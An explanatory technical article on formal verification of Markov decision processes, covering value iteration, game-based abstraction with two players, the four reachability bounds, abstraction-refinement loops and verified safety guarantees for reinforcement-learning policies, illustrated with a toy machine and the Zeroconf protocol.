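# Finite abstractions of Markov decision processes and verified guarantees for reinforcement learning

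## What is being verified, and why does it need a finite model?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system in which a decision-maker picks an action in each state and the system then moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Engineers use MDPs to model robots, communication protocols and power management. MDPs are also the formal basis of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, mostly by computer, to show that a system meets a requirement. For an MDP, the requirement usually concerns a probability, for example that a robot hits a wall within 100 steps with probability at most 0.001.

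If the MDP has a finite and manageable number of states, standard algorithms compute such probabilities directly. But a robot's position and speed are real numbers, so its MDP has infinitely many states and no algorithm can go through them one at a time. A common solution is finite abstraction, which groups the states into finitely many sets and builds a small model whose states are those sets. The model is built so that the probabilities computed from it give provable lower and upper bounds on the true ones.

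### States, actions and policies

An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, some of them initial states $S_0$, a set of actions $A$, and for each state $s$ and action $a$ a probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to each next state $s'$. A policy is a rule that chooses the actions. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, uses the term "adversary" and lists strategy, scheduler and policy as synonyms. Once a policy is fixed, the system becomes a purely random process in which every event has a single probability.

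Most of what follows uses a simplified version of an example from that tutorial. A machine has a task to finish and is in one of three states: *working*, *done* or *failed*. The last two are final. While working, the machine can make either a careful or a risky attempt. A careful attempt finishes the task with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the machine working. A risky attempt finishes the task with probability 0.5 and fails with probability 0.5.

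The reachability probability of a target set $T$ is the probability that a run ever enters $T$. Before anyone has chosen a policy this is a range, and Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, define its two ends by ranging over all policies $\sigma$:

$$p^{\min}_s(T)=\inf_\sigma p^\sigma_s(T), \qquad p^{\max}_s(T)=\sup_\sigma p^\sigma_s(T).$$

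A machine that is always careful ends up in *done* with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. One that takes the risk at once ends up there with probability 0.5. These are the maximum and minimum probabilities, even when mixtures of the two actions are allowed.

A safety property requires a run to stay out of a set of failure states chosen by the designer, so the probability of staying safe is one minus the probability of reaching failure. A reach-avoid property requires the run to enter a goal set without first entering an unsafe set. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car with noisy steering that has to drive into one corner of a square without touching an obstacle or leaving the square. Reach-avoid can be computed as ordinary reachability by making the unsafe states final,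 so that a run that enters one can't go on to reach the goal. Either property can have a horizon, which is a limit of $k$ steps, or no time limit.

### Value iteration

The standard algorithm, value iteration, works through increasing numbers of steps. Let $p_n(s)$ be the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching $T$ from $s$ within $n$ steps. Then $p_n(s)=1$ for every $s$ in $T$, and for every other state $p_0(s)=0$ and

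$$p_n(s)=\max_{a\in A}\ \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,p_{n-1}(s').$$

For each possible first action, the recursion averages the best chances that remain with one step fewer, then keeps the action with the highest average. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the minimum.

For the machine, with *done* as the target, the values start at 1 for *done* and 0 for *working* and *failed*. Only the value of *working* changes.

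| Round | Careful attempt | Risky attempt | New value of *working* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.6 |

The better action depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, the machine should gamble. With two, it should try the careful action first and gamble only if the outcome is still undecided. A third round gives 0.66, and the values keep rising towards 0.75.

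After $n$ rounds, the result is exact for a horizon of $n$ steps, apart from rounding errors. Without a horizon, the algorithm usually stops when two successive rounds barely differ, but this does not bound the distance to the true value. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small MDP whose true maximum is 0.75. PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers, returned 0.7248 for it at a nominal precision of one millionth. The computed values approach the true value from below, so when the target is a set of failure states, stopping early underestimates the probability of failure. Interval iteration fixes this by adding a second sequence that approaches from above and stopping when the two are close enough. It took roughly 300,000 iterations on the same MDP.

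### The claim to prove

For a learned policy, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the verification problem as follows. Given the policy, a set of initial states $S_0$, a set of failure states, a horizon $k$ and a threshold $p_{\text{safe}}$, show that

$$\Pr_s(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps}) \le p_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } s \in S_0.$$

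Equivalently, the worst failure probability over all the initial states must not exceed the threshold.

An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020), includes the cart-pole among its benchmarks. A policy pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. The randomness comes from a faulty actuator, which may, for example, ignore a command with some fixed probability. The initial states are all combinations of position, speed, tilt and rate of tilt within given ranges. The claim must hold for every one of them, so a policy that almost never fails from most initial states, but fails three times in ten from one narrow range of tilts, violates it for any threshold below 0.3, however good its average.

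### What training and testing establish instead

Deep reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network, which takes numbers describing the state and outputs an action or a probability for each action. The training program runs the network in the environment or a simulator, records the rewards, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total reward. This procedure does not compute a failure probability. The program sees finitely many states, and the network's behavior in all other states is a by-product of the weights. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds that a policy's own actions determine which states it will meet, so small errors can build up over a long run even if each decision looks sound.

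A high average reward can also hide failures. Suppose one policy crashes once in 50 runs, earning nothing when it crashes and 100 points otherwise, so its average is 98. A second policy earns 95 points every time and never crashes. Training to maximize expected reward would select the first policy, despite its crashes.

A designer can attach a cost to unsafe behaviour and cap the expected cost, but *SteinGate* (2026) notes that a policy may meet the cap and still cause rare catastrophes, because many harmless runs bring the average down. Lowering the cap does not reliably fix this. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested four families of stricter methods on navigation tasks with many hazards. As the methods pushed harder to reduce cost, the reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130, outside the safe region.

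A limit on expected cost can also bound the probability of ever being unsafe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each step in an unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each step in a safe one, over the steps $0,\dots,T$. Leaving aside discounting, which adds a small correction, the expected total is the sum over all steps of the probability of being unsafe at that step, minus $\delta$. If that total is at most zero, the sum is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of ever being unsafe, which cannot exceed the sum. The remaining difficulty is showing that the trained policy meets the constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that computing the expected cost exactly would take infinitely many runs, so in practice experimenters estimate it from a finite number.

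That leaves testing, which does give a bound on the probability of failure. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval for estimating probabilities. If a policy completes $n$ independent test runs without a failure, the upper end of this interval at confidence level $1-\delta$ is $1-(\delta/2)^{1/n}$. At 95% confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure give a bound of about 0.0037, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3.7 million such runs. But the bound is on the average failure probability over the distribution from which the tester drew the starting states. It doesn't cover any particular starting state, so testing can miss the narrow range of bad tilts.

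The confidence level describes the procedure. If many testers repeated the whole exercise, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability, but nobody can tell whether a particular interval does. Some popular formulas produce intervals that contain the true probability less often than stated. The textbook Wald interval, for example, has zero width after a test without failures, as if failure were impossible. Budde and colleagues found that many tools use methods of this type and err more often than their stated confidence allows.

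A sound bound is stronger than a statistical estimate because, if its assumptions hold, the true probability cannot lie on the wrong side of it. Budde and colleagues also use the word "sound" for a statistical method whose error rate stays within its stated limit, which is a weaker property. Sound bounds require more assumptions, however. Bacci and Parker's 2020 method needs a known model of the physics and of the actuator faults, whereas a tester only has to be able to run the system. The two approaches can also be combined. If someone estimates the transition probabilities from data at 95% confidence and then computes a bound from them by exact reasoning, the bound holds with only 95% confidence.

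### From states to blocks

Value iteration stores a number for every state. This is often practical when there are finitely many states. Forejt and colleagues, for example, report solving a network protocol model with 1,870,338 states in 16.6 seconds on an ordinary computer. But the state of the cart-pole is four real numbers, so a table of its states would need infinitely many rows.

Bacci and Parker observe that if each step has finitely many possible outcomes, then $k$ steps from a single starting state lead to finitely many states, and a finite calculation gives the exact failure probability. But the set of starting states is infinite. Repeating the calculation on a fine grid of starting points proves nothing about the points in between unless we know something about how fast the failure probability can change from one point to the next.

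An abstraction covers the points in between by partitioning the state space into finitely many blocks, or cells when the space is continuous, so that each concrete state belongs to exactly one block. Each block becomes one state of the finite model, which therefore does not record where in the block the system is.

Suppose the machine's *working* state does not record its temperature. When the machine is cool, a careful attempt has the probabilities given above, 0.3 for finishing and 0.1 for failing. When it is hot, both are 0.2, and at intermediate temperatures each probability lies between its hot and cool values. A model with a single *working* block cannot give the careful action one probability distribution. For a machine that is always careful, assuming the worst case at every step gives a failure probability of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and assuming the best case gives 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The true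 value lies between these bounds however the temperature changes. The gap between them comes entirely from the grouping, and splitting the block by temperature can narrow it. Some abstractions represent the missing knowledge by adding a second player who picks the concrete state, which makes the model a stochastic game, while others put intervals on the transition probabilities, which gives an interval MDP.

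Verification depends on the upper bound, which is the pessimistic value. A threshold of 0.6 is proved because the upper bound is below it. A threshold of 0.4 is neither proved nor refuted, because we cannot tell from the upper bound alone whether the machine is too dangerous or the block is too coarse.

### Three tasks

Work on finite abstractions has three aims, and a bound obtained for one is not necessarily useful for another. The original machine, without the temperature, shows how they differ.

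**Bounding what any policy can do.** Kattenbelt and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on both the minimum and the maximum probability of an event over all policies. For the machine, the probability of failure is between 0.25 and 0.5 under every policy. This approach suits systems whose choices the designer does not control, such as the order in which the parts of a network act. If the maximum failure probability is low, every policy is safe, including learned ones. The maximum is seldom low for a controller, because the possible policies include bad ones, such as always pushing the cart to the left, which makes the pole fall.

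A finite model can also be used to find a good policy and bound its probability of success. Riccardi and colleagues seek a policy that satisfies a reach-avoid property with probability at least $\lambda$, 0.9 in their example, and keeps a separate cost, such as control effort, as low as that threshold permits. For the machine, the best policy is to be careful every time, which keeps the probability of failure to 0.25.

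**Checking a policy that already exists.** Bacci and Parker address this problem, in which training is over and only the behaviour of this one policy matters. If the machine's policy randomly chooses to be careful with probability 0.6 before each attempt, its overall probability of failure is 0.26/0.64, or about 0.41. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish this kind of checking from falsification, the search for a run that breaks the requirement. Falsification is good at finding faults, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

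### When grouping loses nothing

There is an ideal case in which a block model gives exact answers. A bisimulation is an equivalence relation on the states such that any two equivalent states $s$ and $t$ have the same labels or rewards (both are failure states, say, or neither is) and, for every action $a$ and every equivalence class $C$,

$$\sum_{s'\in C}P(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'\in C}P(t,a,s').$$

*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits probabilistic bisimulation to Larsen and Skou in 1991, and its definition for MDPs to Givan and colleagues in 2003. Dean and Givan had already used the idea in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997). They call a partition homogeneous when, for each action, all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to each block. Their algorithm starts from any partition and finds the coarsest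 homogeneous one that refines it, and a solution of the resulting smaller MDP solves the original. Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of PCTL, a logic for statements about probabilities over time, with or without step limits. The reduction therefore preserves much more than reachability, and *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) can replace each block by a single state.

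If temperature had no effect on the machine's chances of success and failure, all its working states would be bisimilar and the three-state model would be exact. But bisimilarity requires these probabilities to be equal. If a careful attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 at one temperature and 0.299 at another, and fails with probability 0.1 at both, the two states are not bisimilar, though the difference hardly matters in practice. Every MDP has at least one bisimulation, which makes each state equivalent only to itself. In a continuous system whose probabilities vary gradually with the state, this may be the only bisimulation, and it does not reduce the number of states. A practical abstraction therefore groups states that are only similar, and gives an interval instead of the exact value that a bisimulation would give.

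## How does a stochastic game keep the abstraction's uncertainty apart from the agent's choices?

Grouping concrete states into blocks leaves two decisions open at every step of the finite model. One is which action to take, as in the original MDP. The other is which concrete state of the block the system is in, which is already known in the original MDP. *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2006) assigns these decisions to two different players of a stochastic game.

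The separation matters because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. If the probability of success varies because some policies are better than others, the designer should pick a good policy, but if it varies because a block contains dissimilar states, the designer needs smaller blocks. A model that combines the two gives a single range, and the designer can't tell from its width which remedy to apply.

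### Building the game

In a turn-based stochastic game, a token moves around a finite graph. Each vertex belongs to player 1, player 2 or chance. A player chooses where the token goes next from their own vertices, and at a chance vertex the next position is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. An MDP is the special case with only one player.

The construction starts from a partition of the MDP's states in which the target set is a block of its own. Each step of the MDP then becomes three moves:

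1. Player 1 picks a concrete state $s$ from the current block.
2. Player 2 picks one of the actions available in $s$.
3. Chance picks the next block, with the probabilities that this action has from $s$.

In *Automated Quantitative Software Verification*, Kattenbelt (2010) calls player 1 "A", for abstraction, and player 2 "C", for concrete, because player 2 makes only choices that already exist in the concrete model. A strategy for player 2 therefore serves as a policy.

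The third move requires probabilities of blocks, whereas the MDP supplies probabilities of states. If an action leads to the next state with distribution $\mu$, its lifted distribution $\bar\mu$ adds up the probabilities inside each block $B$:

$$\bar\mu(B)=\sum_{s'\in B}\mu(s').$$

Suppose states $u$ and $w$ share a block, and an action leads to the goal with probability 0.5, to $u$ with 0.2 and to $w$ with 0.3. The lifted distribution gives 0.5 to the goal and 0.5 to that block. An action with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has the same lifted distribution, so the finite model represents both actions the same way.

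Giving player 1 a separate move for every concrete state would make the game larger than the MDP. But the chosen state $s$ affects the rest of the game only through $L(s)$, the set of lifted distributions it offers to player 2. If $L(s)=L(t)$, picking $s$ or $t$ gives player 2 the same options, and after the chance move the game keeps no record of which was picked, so one vertex can represent both. A block with a million states but only three different sets $L(s)$ gives player 1 three moves. If all the states in each block have the same set, as in Dean and Givan's homogeneous partitions, player 1 has nothing to decide and the game is an ordinary MDP.

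Merging ignores action names, so states $s$ and $t$ merge even if the effects of actions $a$ and $b$ in $s$ are swapped in $t$. This is harmless when computing the minimum and maximum, because a policy may use different actions in different states, but it matters when extracting a controller from the game.

The same construction handles expected rewards, such as the expected time to finish a task. Kattenbelt and colleagues store each lifted distribution together with its reward, so states that earn different rewards remain distinct. The 2006 version did not, so it required a partition under which states with equal lifted choices always had equal rewards.

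### Four bounds

Once both players have fixed their strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, only chance is left, and the token reaches the target $T$ from block $B$ with a single probability $p_B^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(T)$. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker proved that for every concrete state $s$ in $B$,

$$\inf_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}p_B^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(T)\ \le\ p_s^{\min}(T)\ \le\ \sup_{\sigma_1}\inf_{\sigma_2}p_B^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(T),$$

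$$\sup_{\sigma_2}\inf_{\sigma_1}p_B^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(T)\ \le\ p_s^{\max}(T)\ \le\ \sup_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}p_B^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(T).$$

Player 2 minimises in the first line and maximises in the second, as do the policies that define $p^{\min}$ and $p^{\max}$. Player 1 represents the information lost in the abstraction, so it minimises the probability for a lower bound and maximises it for an upper bound. The same four formulas bound the minimum and maximum expected reward.

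Value iteration computes these numbers with one extra operation per round. For the lower bound on the maximum, the values start as they do for an MDP, and each block outside the target gets

$$v_n(B)=\min_{s\in B}\ \max_{\mu\in L(s)}\ \sum_{B'}\mu(B')\,v_{n-1}(B').$$

The other bounds come from changing the two operations. The upper bound on the minimum uses max and then min. The lower bound on the minimum uses min twice, and the upper bound on the maximum uses max twice. In these last two cases the players cooperate, so the calculation is the same as for an ordinary MDP. The theorem applies to the exact values of the game, so a program that stops early can return an upper bound that is slightly too low, as it can with MDPs.

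Take a block with two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, in which each action either reaches the goal or fails for good. The probabilities of reaching the goal are:

| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| From $s_1$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| From $s_2$ | 0.6 | 0.2 |

To minimise, player 2 picks $b$ in either state, which gives 0.5 or 0.2 depending on the state player 1 picked. The minimum therefore lies in [0.2, 0.5]. To maximise, player 2 picks $a$, and the maximum lies in [0.6, 0.9].

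Merging the two players into one turns the finite model into an ordinary MDP with four options in this block. The lowest value is 0.2 and the highest 0.9, so we learn only that both the minimum and the maximum lie in [0.2, 0.9]. The game also gave the bounds 0.5 and 0.6, which the merged model loses. Without the 0.6, a designer can't tell that some policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.6 from anywhere in the block. Without the 0.5, the designer can't rule out that every policy succeeds with probability at least 0.55.

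Even if every concrete state has its own block, a merged model still gives an interval from the minimum to the maximum probability of reaching the target. If the worst policy almost never reaches the target and the best one almost always does, the interval is nearly [0, 1] for every partition. In the game, the gap between the two bounds on the maximum comes only from the grouping, so it measures how good the partition is. Methods that split blocks automatically rely on this gap.

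Kattenbelt and colleagues point out that earlier abstractions in the form of MDPs gave only a lower bound on the minimum and an upper bound on the maximum. Such abstractions are better suited to Markov chains, which are MDPs with no choice of action. In a Markov chain the minimum and maximum are equal, so the two bounds enclose the true value.

The machine with the hidden temperature shows the difference over many steps. Heat worsens the odds of a careful attempt. Suppose that a risky attempt has an even chance of success at any temperature. The maximum probability of finishing is then 0.5 if player 1 always makes the machine hot and 0.75 if player 1 always makes it cool. The minimum is exactly 0.5, because player 2 can take the risky attempt immediately and careful attempts never give a lower probability. The game therefore bounds the minimum by [0.5, 0.5] and the maximum by [0.5, 0.75],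 so measuring the temperature could narrow only the bounds on the maximum. A merged model gives [0.5, 0.75] for both.

Published examples show gaps of similar size. In one by Kattenbelt and colleagues, an MDP with seven states becomes a game with four blocks. The true minimum probability of reaching the target is 0.15. The game bounds this minimum within [0, 0.5], and a plain MDP abstraction bounds it within [0, 1]. In an example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the true minimum is 15/19 (about 0.789) and the true maximum is 18/19 (about 0.947). The game bounds the minimum within [0.7, 0.889] and the maximum within [0.889, 1], whereas the plain MDP abstraction gives [0.7, 1] for both.

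### Why the bounds hold

Kattenbelt and colleagues prove the theorem using the finest partition, in which every concrete state is its own block. Player 1 then never has more than one move, so the game is the original MDP. The lower and upper bounds on the minimum therefore both equal its true value, and the same holds for the maximum. The rest of the proof shows that merging blocks can only lower the lower bounds and raise the upper ones.

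If each block of a coarse partition is a union of blocks of a fine one, the players can reproduce the outcome of any pair of fine-game strategies in the coarse game. After any sequence of coarse moves, each player chooses the next move with the conditional probability that it would have occurred in the fine game, given that sequence. The token then reaches the target with the same probability in both games. The infimum of this probability over all pairs of strategies is therefore at least as low in the coarse game, and the supremum at least as high, so refining the partition cannot loosen the lower bound on the minimum or the upper bound on the maximum.

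For the other two bounds the players oppose each other, so the proof has to show that coarsening helps player 1 and not player 2. Any strategy for player 2 in the coarse game carries over to the fine one. When player 2 selects a coarse lifted distribution in some state, at least one action available in that state has that distribution, and player 2 can use the action in the fine game. Player 1 has fewer states to choose from in each fine block. If player 2 behaves the same way in both games, player 1 can raise or lower the probability no further in the fine game than in the coarse one. The fine game's lower bound on the maximum is therefore at least as high as the coarse game's, and its upper bound on the minimum is at least as low.

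Comparing any partition with the finest one proves the theorem. The same argument works whenever one partition refines another, so splitting blocks never loosens any of the four bounds.

The bounds can still be far apart. Suppose a block contains two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, where $s_1$ always moves to $s_2$ and $s_2$ always moves to the goal. The system then reaches the goal within two steps from either state. But player 1 chooses a state afresh on every visit to the block, and can keep the token there forever by picking $s_1$ each time. The lower bound is therefore 0, while the upper bound is 1. Because the abstraction doesn't record the move from $s_1$ to $s_2$, player 1 can make a sequence of choices that no run of the concrete system could produce. Splitting the block makes the bounds exact.

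### Who moves first

Player 1 chooses the state first, so player 2 knows it when choosing an action. In a variant of the table, $a$ succeeds with probability 0.9 from $s_1$ and 0.1 from $s_2$, while $b$ succeeds with probability 0.1 from $s_1$ and 0.9 from $s_2$. Whichever state player 1 picks, player 2 has an action that succeeds with probability 0.9, so the lower bound on the maximum is 0.9. Both states offer the same pair of lifted distributions, so they merge into one vertex, and all four bounds are exact.

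A controller that sees only the block and always plays one action can guarantee much less. If it plays $a$, the system may be in $s_2$, and if it plays $b$, the system may be in $s_1$. Writing $p(s,a)$ for the probability of success,

$$\max_a\min_s p(s,a)=0.1,\qquad \min_s\max_a p(s,a)=0.9.$$

Tossing a fair coin between the actions raises the guarantee to 0.5, which is still well below 0.9.

The order of moves differs from the order of "sup" and "inf" in the formulas for the bounds. A strategy is a plan with a response to every position that may come up, and for these games $\sup_{\sigma_2}\inf_{\sigma_1}$ and $\inf_{\sigma_1}\sup_{\sigma_2}$ are equal. The values 0.9 and 0.1 differ because player 2 has different information when choosing an action.

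A lower bound of 0.9 on the maximum therefore means that some policy that observes the concrete state succeeds with probability at least 0.9. A designer can build such a policy from player 2's best strategy in the game, which selects one lifted distribution from each set $L(s)$. At run time, the controller reads the concrete state $s$ and plays an action whose lifted distribution is the selected one. In the example, it plays $a$ in $s_1$ and $b$ in $s_2$. The lower bound holds for this controller because player 1 could have picked any sequence of concrete states that a run goes through. The controller must distinguish $s_1$ from $s_2$, so a table with one action per block is not enough.

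The distinction makes no difference in a block where the same action is best in every state. With the original numbers, $a$ is better than $b$ from both states, and a controller that plays $a$ throughout the block guarantees 0.6.

A designer who wants a simple table can instead build a game in which the controller moves first. Hahn, Norman and colleagues compare the two orders of play in *Game-based Abstraction and Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Hybrid Systems*, which covers systems that combine continuous motion with random jumps. In their "environment abstraction", the controller picks an action knowing only the abstract state, and then a single opponent chooses the concrete state and the environment's behaviour. For the example with the reversed actions, this game would bound the maximum by [0.1, 0.9]. These bounds are looser, but Hahn and colleagues find the model easier to construct,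 because existing tools for hybrid systems can only approximate the sets of states that the more precise game needs.

When the controller moves first, it may also pick an action that is not available in every state of the block. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a thermostat command that becomes available after 0.5 time units, and an abstract state that covers times from 0.3 to 0.9. If the controller picks the command in that abstract state, the opponent may choose a time before 0.5. The model then moves to a sink state, which counts as the worst outcome for the controller. At run time, the controller finds the abstract state that contains the current readings and carries out the action stored for it. The designer can compute bounds on the controller's performance in advance.

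### A network protocol

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the state-first game on Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device joining a local network give itself an IP address. The new device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and broadcasts four probes, two seconds apart, to check whether the address is taken. If another device already uses the address, it replies, and the new device starts again with another random address. But messages can get lost, so the new device may receive no reply and take an address that is already in use. The model assigns probabilities to the choice of address and to the loss of messages. It gives only a range for each message's delay, for example 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for one device and 0.6 to 0.9 seconds for another, and player 2 chooses the delay within that range.

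The researchers chose the partition by hand, using their knowledge of the protocol. They replaced the individual addresses with two values, "fresh" and "in use". For a broadcast, the blocks record how long ago it began, whether the address it carries is fresh or in use, and how many devices have yet to receive it, but not which ones. With 8 existing devices and 64 addresses, the partition reduced 838,905 states to 881 and 2,439,600 transitions to 1,850. The game's size grows only linearly with the number of devices and does not depend on the number of addresses.

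The full model was still small enough for PRISM to solve, so the true values are available for comparison:

| 8 devices, 64 addresses | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum expected time (seconds) | 8.1088 | 8.1448 | 8.2190 |
| Maximum expected time (seconds) | 8.1231 | 8.2252 | 8.3047 |
| Minimum probability of getting a fresh address | 0.99993776 | 0.99998722 | 0.99999984 |

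All four bounds on the expected time are within 1.3% of the true values, partly because the protocol's waiting periods alone take eight seconds. The minimum expected delay beyond those eight seconds is 0.145 seconds, and its upper bound is 0.219, about 50% higher. The probabilities of success are even closer to each other, but the probabilities of failure differ by a much larger factor. The worst-case probability that the newcomer ends up with an address already in use is 0.000013, and the game's upper bound is 0.000062, almost five times as high. The protocol would meet a requirement that this probability be at most 0.00002, but the bound from this partition is too loose to prove it.

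The partition also discards information that affects the expected time. For 4 devices and 32 addresses, the bounds on the expected time are practically identical to those in the table, presumably because a random address is again taken with probability one in eight. The true values differ, however, and the minimum expected time in this smaller network is 8.1572 seconds.

In these experiments a program built the whole MDP before grouping its states, so the abstraction did not yet help with systems too large to build. Kattenbelt constructs games directly from the source code of C programs, where two 32-bit integer variables alone have $2^{64}$ combinations of values. The method handled network programs of about 1,000 lines, but constructing the games often took a lot of computation, partly because there was no clear way to build an approximate game when the exact one took too much computation.

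*Verification and Refutation of Probabilistic Specifications via Games* (Kattenbelt and Huth, 2009) defines an order on games that ranges from small, imprecise abstractions of an MDP to large, precise ones. A tool can then accept looser bounds to reduce the computation needed to construct the abstraction. The paper also extends the method from reachability to every formula of the logic PCTL, using a semantics with four truth values. This covers nested requirements, such as that with probability at least 0.9 a system reaches a state from which its probability of failure is at most 0.01. A related report by Kattenbelt and Huth, *Abstraction Framework for Markov Decision Processes and PCTL via Games*, adapts the games further and defines a simulation order between them that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

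## How is the finite model refined, and when does the process stop?

Wachter and Zhang (2010) proved in *Best Probabilistic Transformers* that, for a given partition, the game gives the tightest bounds of any valid abstraction that keeps one number per block. A designer who needs a smaller gap between the bounds therefore has to split blocks. Kwiatkowska and colleagues chose their blocks for Zeroconf by hand, but a program can choose them instead, because player 1's choices in the game show which states should not share a block.

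### The refinement loop

Kattenbelt and colleagues wrote such a program. It takes an MDP, a target set, a starting partition and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, and repeats four steps:

1. Build the game for the current partition.
2. Compute the lower and upper bounds for every block, and record which states player 1 picks in each calculation.
3. If the gap at the initial states is below $\varepsilon$, stop and return both bounds.
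4. Otherwise, split blocks according to the recorded picks and go back to step 1.

The starting partition in their experiments has only three blocks, which hold the initial states, the target states and everything else.

Each round reuses results from the one before. Splitting a block never loosens its bounds, so its old lower bound also holds for the new blocks made from it, and value iteration can start there instead of at zero. The program then calculates the upper bounds, starting from the lower bounds it has just computed. If a block's two bounds already agree, the program doesn't recompute its bounds or split it. On the largest model of a randomised consensus protocol, these shortcuts cut solving time by about 42,000 seconds, to about 12,000 seconds.

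The prototype stopped value iteration when successive values differed by less than one part in a million, so a strict proof would need a sound method, such as interval iteration, in step 2.

### Choosing which states to separate

For the maximum probability of reaching the target, player 2 maximises in both calculations, while player 1 minimises for the lower bound and maximises for the upper bound. If player 1 made the same choice in each block in both calculations, player 2 would face the same problem twice and the two bounds would be equal. So if the bounds differ, player 1 must have chosen differently in at least one block.

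Strategy-based splitting compares an optimal strategy for the lower bound with one for the upper bound. If player 1 picks differently in a block under the two strategies, the method splits that block into up to three parts: the states that offer the lifted choices picked for the lower bound, the states that offer those picked for the upper bound, and the rest.

Several picks may be equally good, and strategy-based splitting uses only one of them. Value-based splitting uses them all. If $v^{\text{lb}}$ denotes the lower bounds, the states of block $B$ that attain its lower bound are

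$$B_{\text{lb}}=\Big\{s\in B:\ \max_{\mu\in L(s)}\sum_{B'}\mu(B')\,v^{\text{lb}}(B')=v^{\text{lb}}(B)\Big\},$$

and $B_{\text{ub}}$ is the corresponding set for the upper bounds. The program divides $B$ into the states that belong only to $B_{\text{lb}}$, only to $B_{\text{ub}}$, to both, or to neither. This too must split something while a gap remains. If the two sets were equal in every block, player 1's best strategy for the upper bound would also be optimal for the lower bound, and the bounds would coincide.

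Suppose a block contains three states, and every action either reaches the goal or fails for good:

| State | Goal probability of each action | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $s_2$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $s_3$ | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.9 |

The maximum lies in [0.6, 0.9]. For the lower bound, player 1 has to pick $s_2$, but for the upper bound, $s_1$ and $s_3$ are equally good. If the recorded strategy uses $s_1$, strategy-based splitting puts $s_2$ in one block, $s_1$ in another and the leftover state $s_3$ in a third. Value-based splitting keeps $s_1$ and $s_3$ together because both attain 0.9. The two blocks $\{s_2\}$ and $\{s_1,s_3\}$ already give the exact values, 0.6 and 0.9, so the third block is unnecessary.

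The states $s_1$ and $s_3$ are not bisimilar, because only $s_3$ has an action that reaches the goal with probability 0.3. Refinement can therefore produce an exact model that is smaller than the one bisimulation gives, but it is exact only for the property used to refine it. The minimum probability of reaching the goal is 0.9 from $s_1$ and 0.3 from $s_3$, so a designer who later needs the minimum has to split $\{s_1,s_3\}$.

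### When the loop must end

The refinement loop always ends for a finite MDP. Every round splits at least one block, an MDP with $n$ states allows at most $n-1$ splits, and the partition with one state per block is exact. In the worst case, the loop ends only when it has recovered the original MDP, so the final model is not guaranteed to be small.

Kattenbelt and colleagues extend the guarantee to infinite MDPs whose states fall into finitely many bisimulation classes, provided that the starting partition does not separate bisimilar states. Each block is then a union of classes. Bisimilar states have the same probability of moving to each class, and therefore to each block, so player 2 has the same lifted choices in bisimilar states. Neither splitting rule separates states with the same lifted choices, so the number of blocks never exceeds the number of classes and the loop has to stop.

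Without this condition, the loop can run forever, as a simple counter shows. The counter starts at some whole number and drops by one at each step until it reaches zero, which is the goal, so the true probability of success is 1 from every state. No two starting values are bisimilar, since they take different numbers of steps to reach zero. With the blocks {0} and {1, 2, 3, …}, the bounds for the second block are 0 and 1, because player 1 can keep the token there by picking a number above 1 on every visit. The loop splits off 1, then 2, then 3, but the remaining infinite block always has the bounds 0 and 1. The loop therefore runs forever if the counter may start at any number, though it stops after a few rounds if the counter is sure to start at 5.

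Systems with continuous states rarely have finitely many bisimulation classes, so this theorem usually does not apply to them.

### The 2010 experiments

Kattenbelt and colleagues tested both splitting rules on five families of protocol models. They stopped when the gap at the initial states was less than 0.0001 times the upper bound. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family, along with the time PRISM took to solve the same MDP without abstraction.

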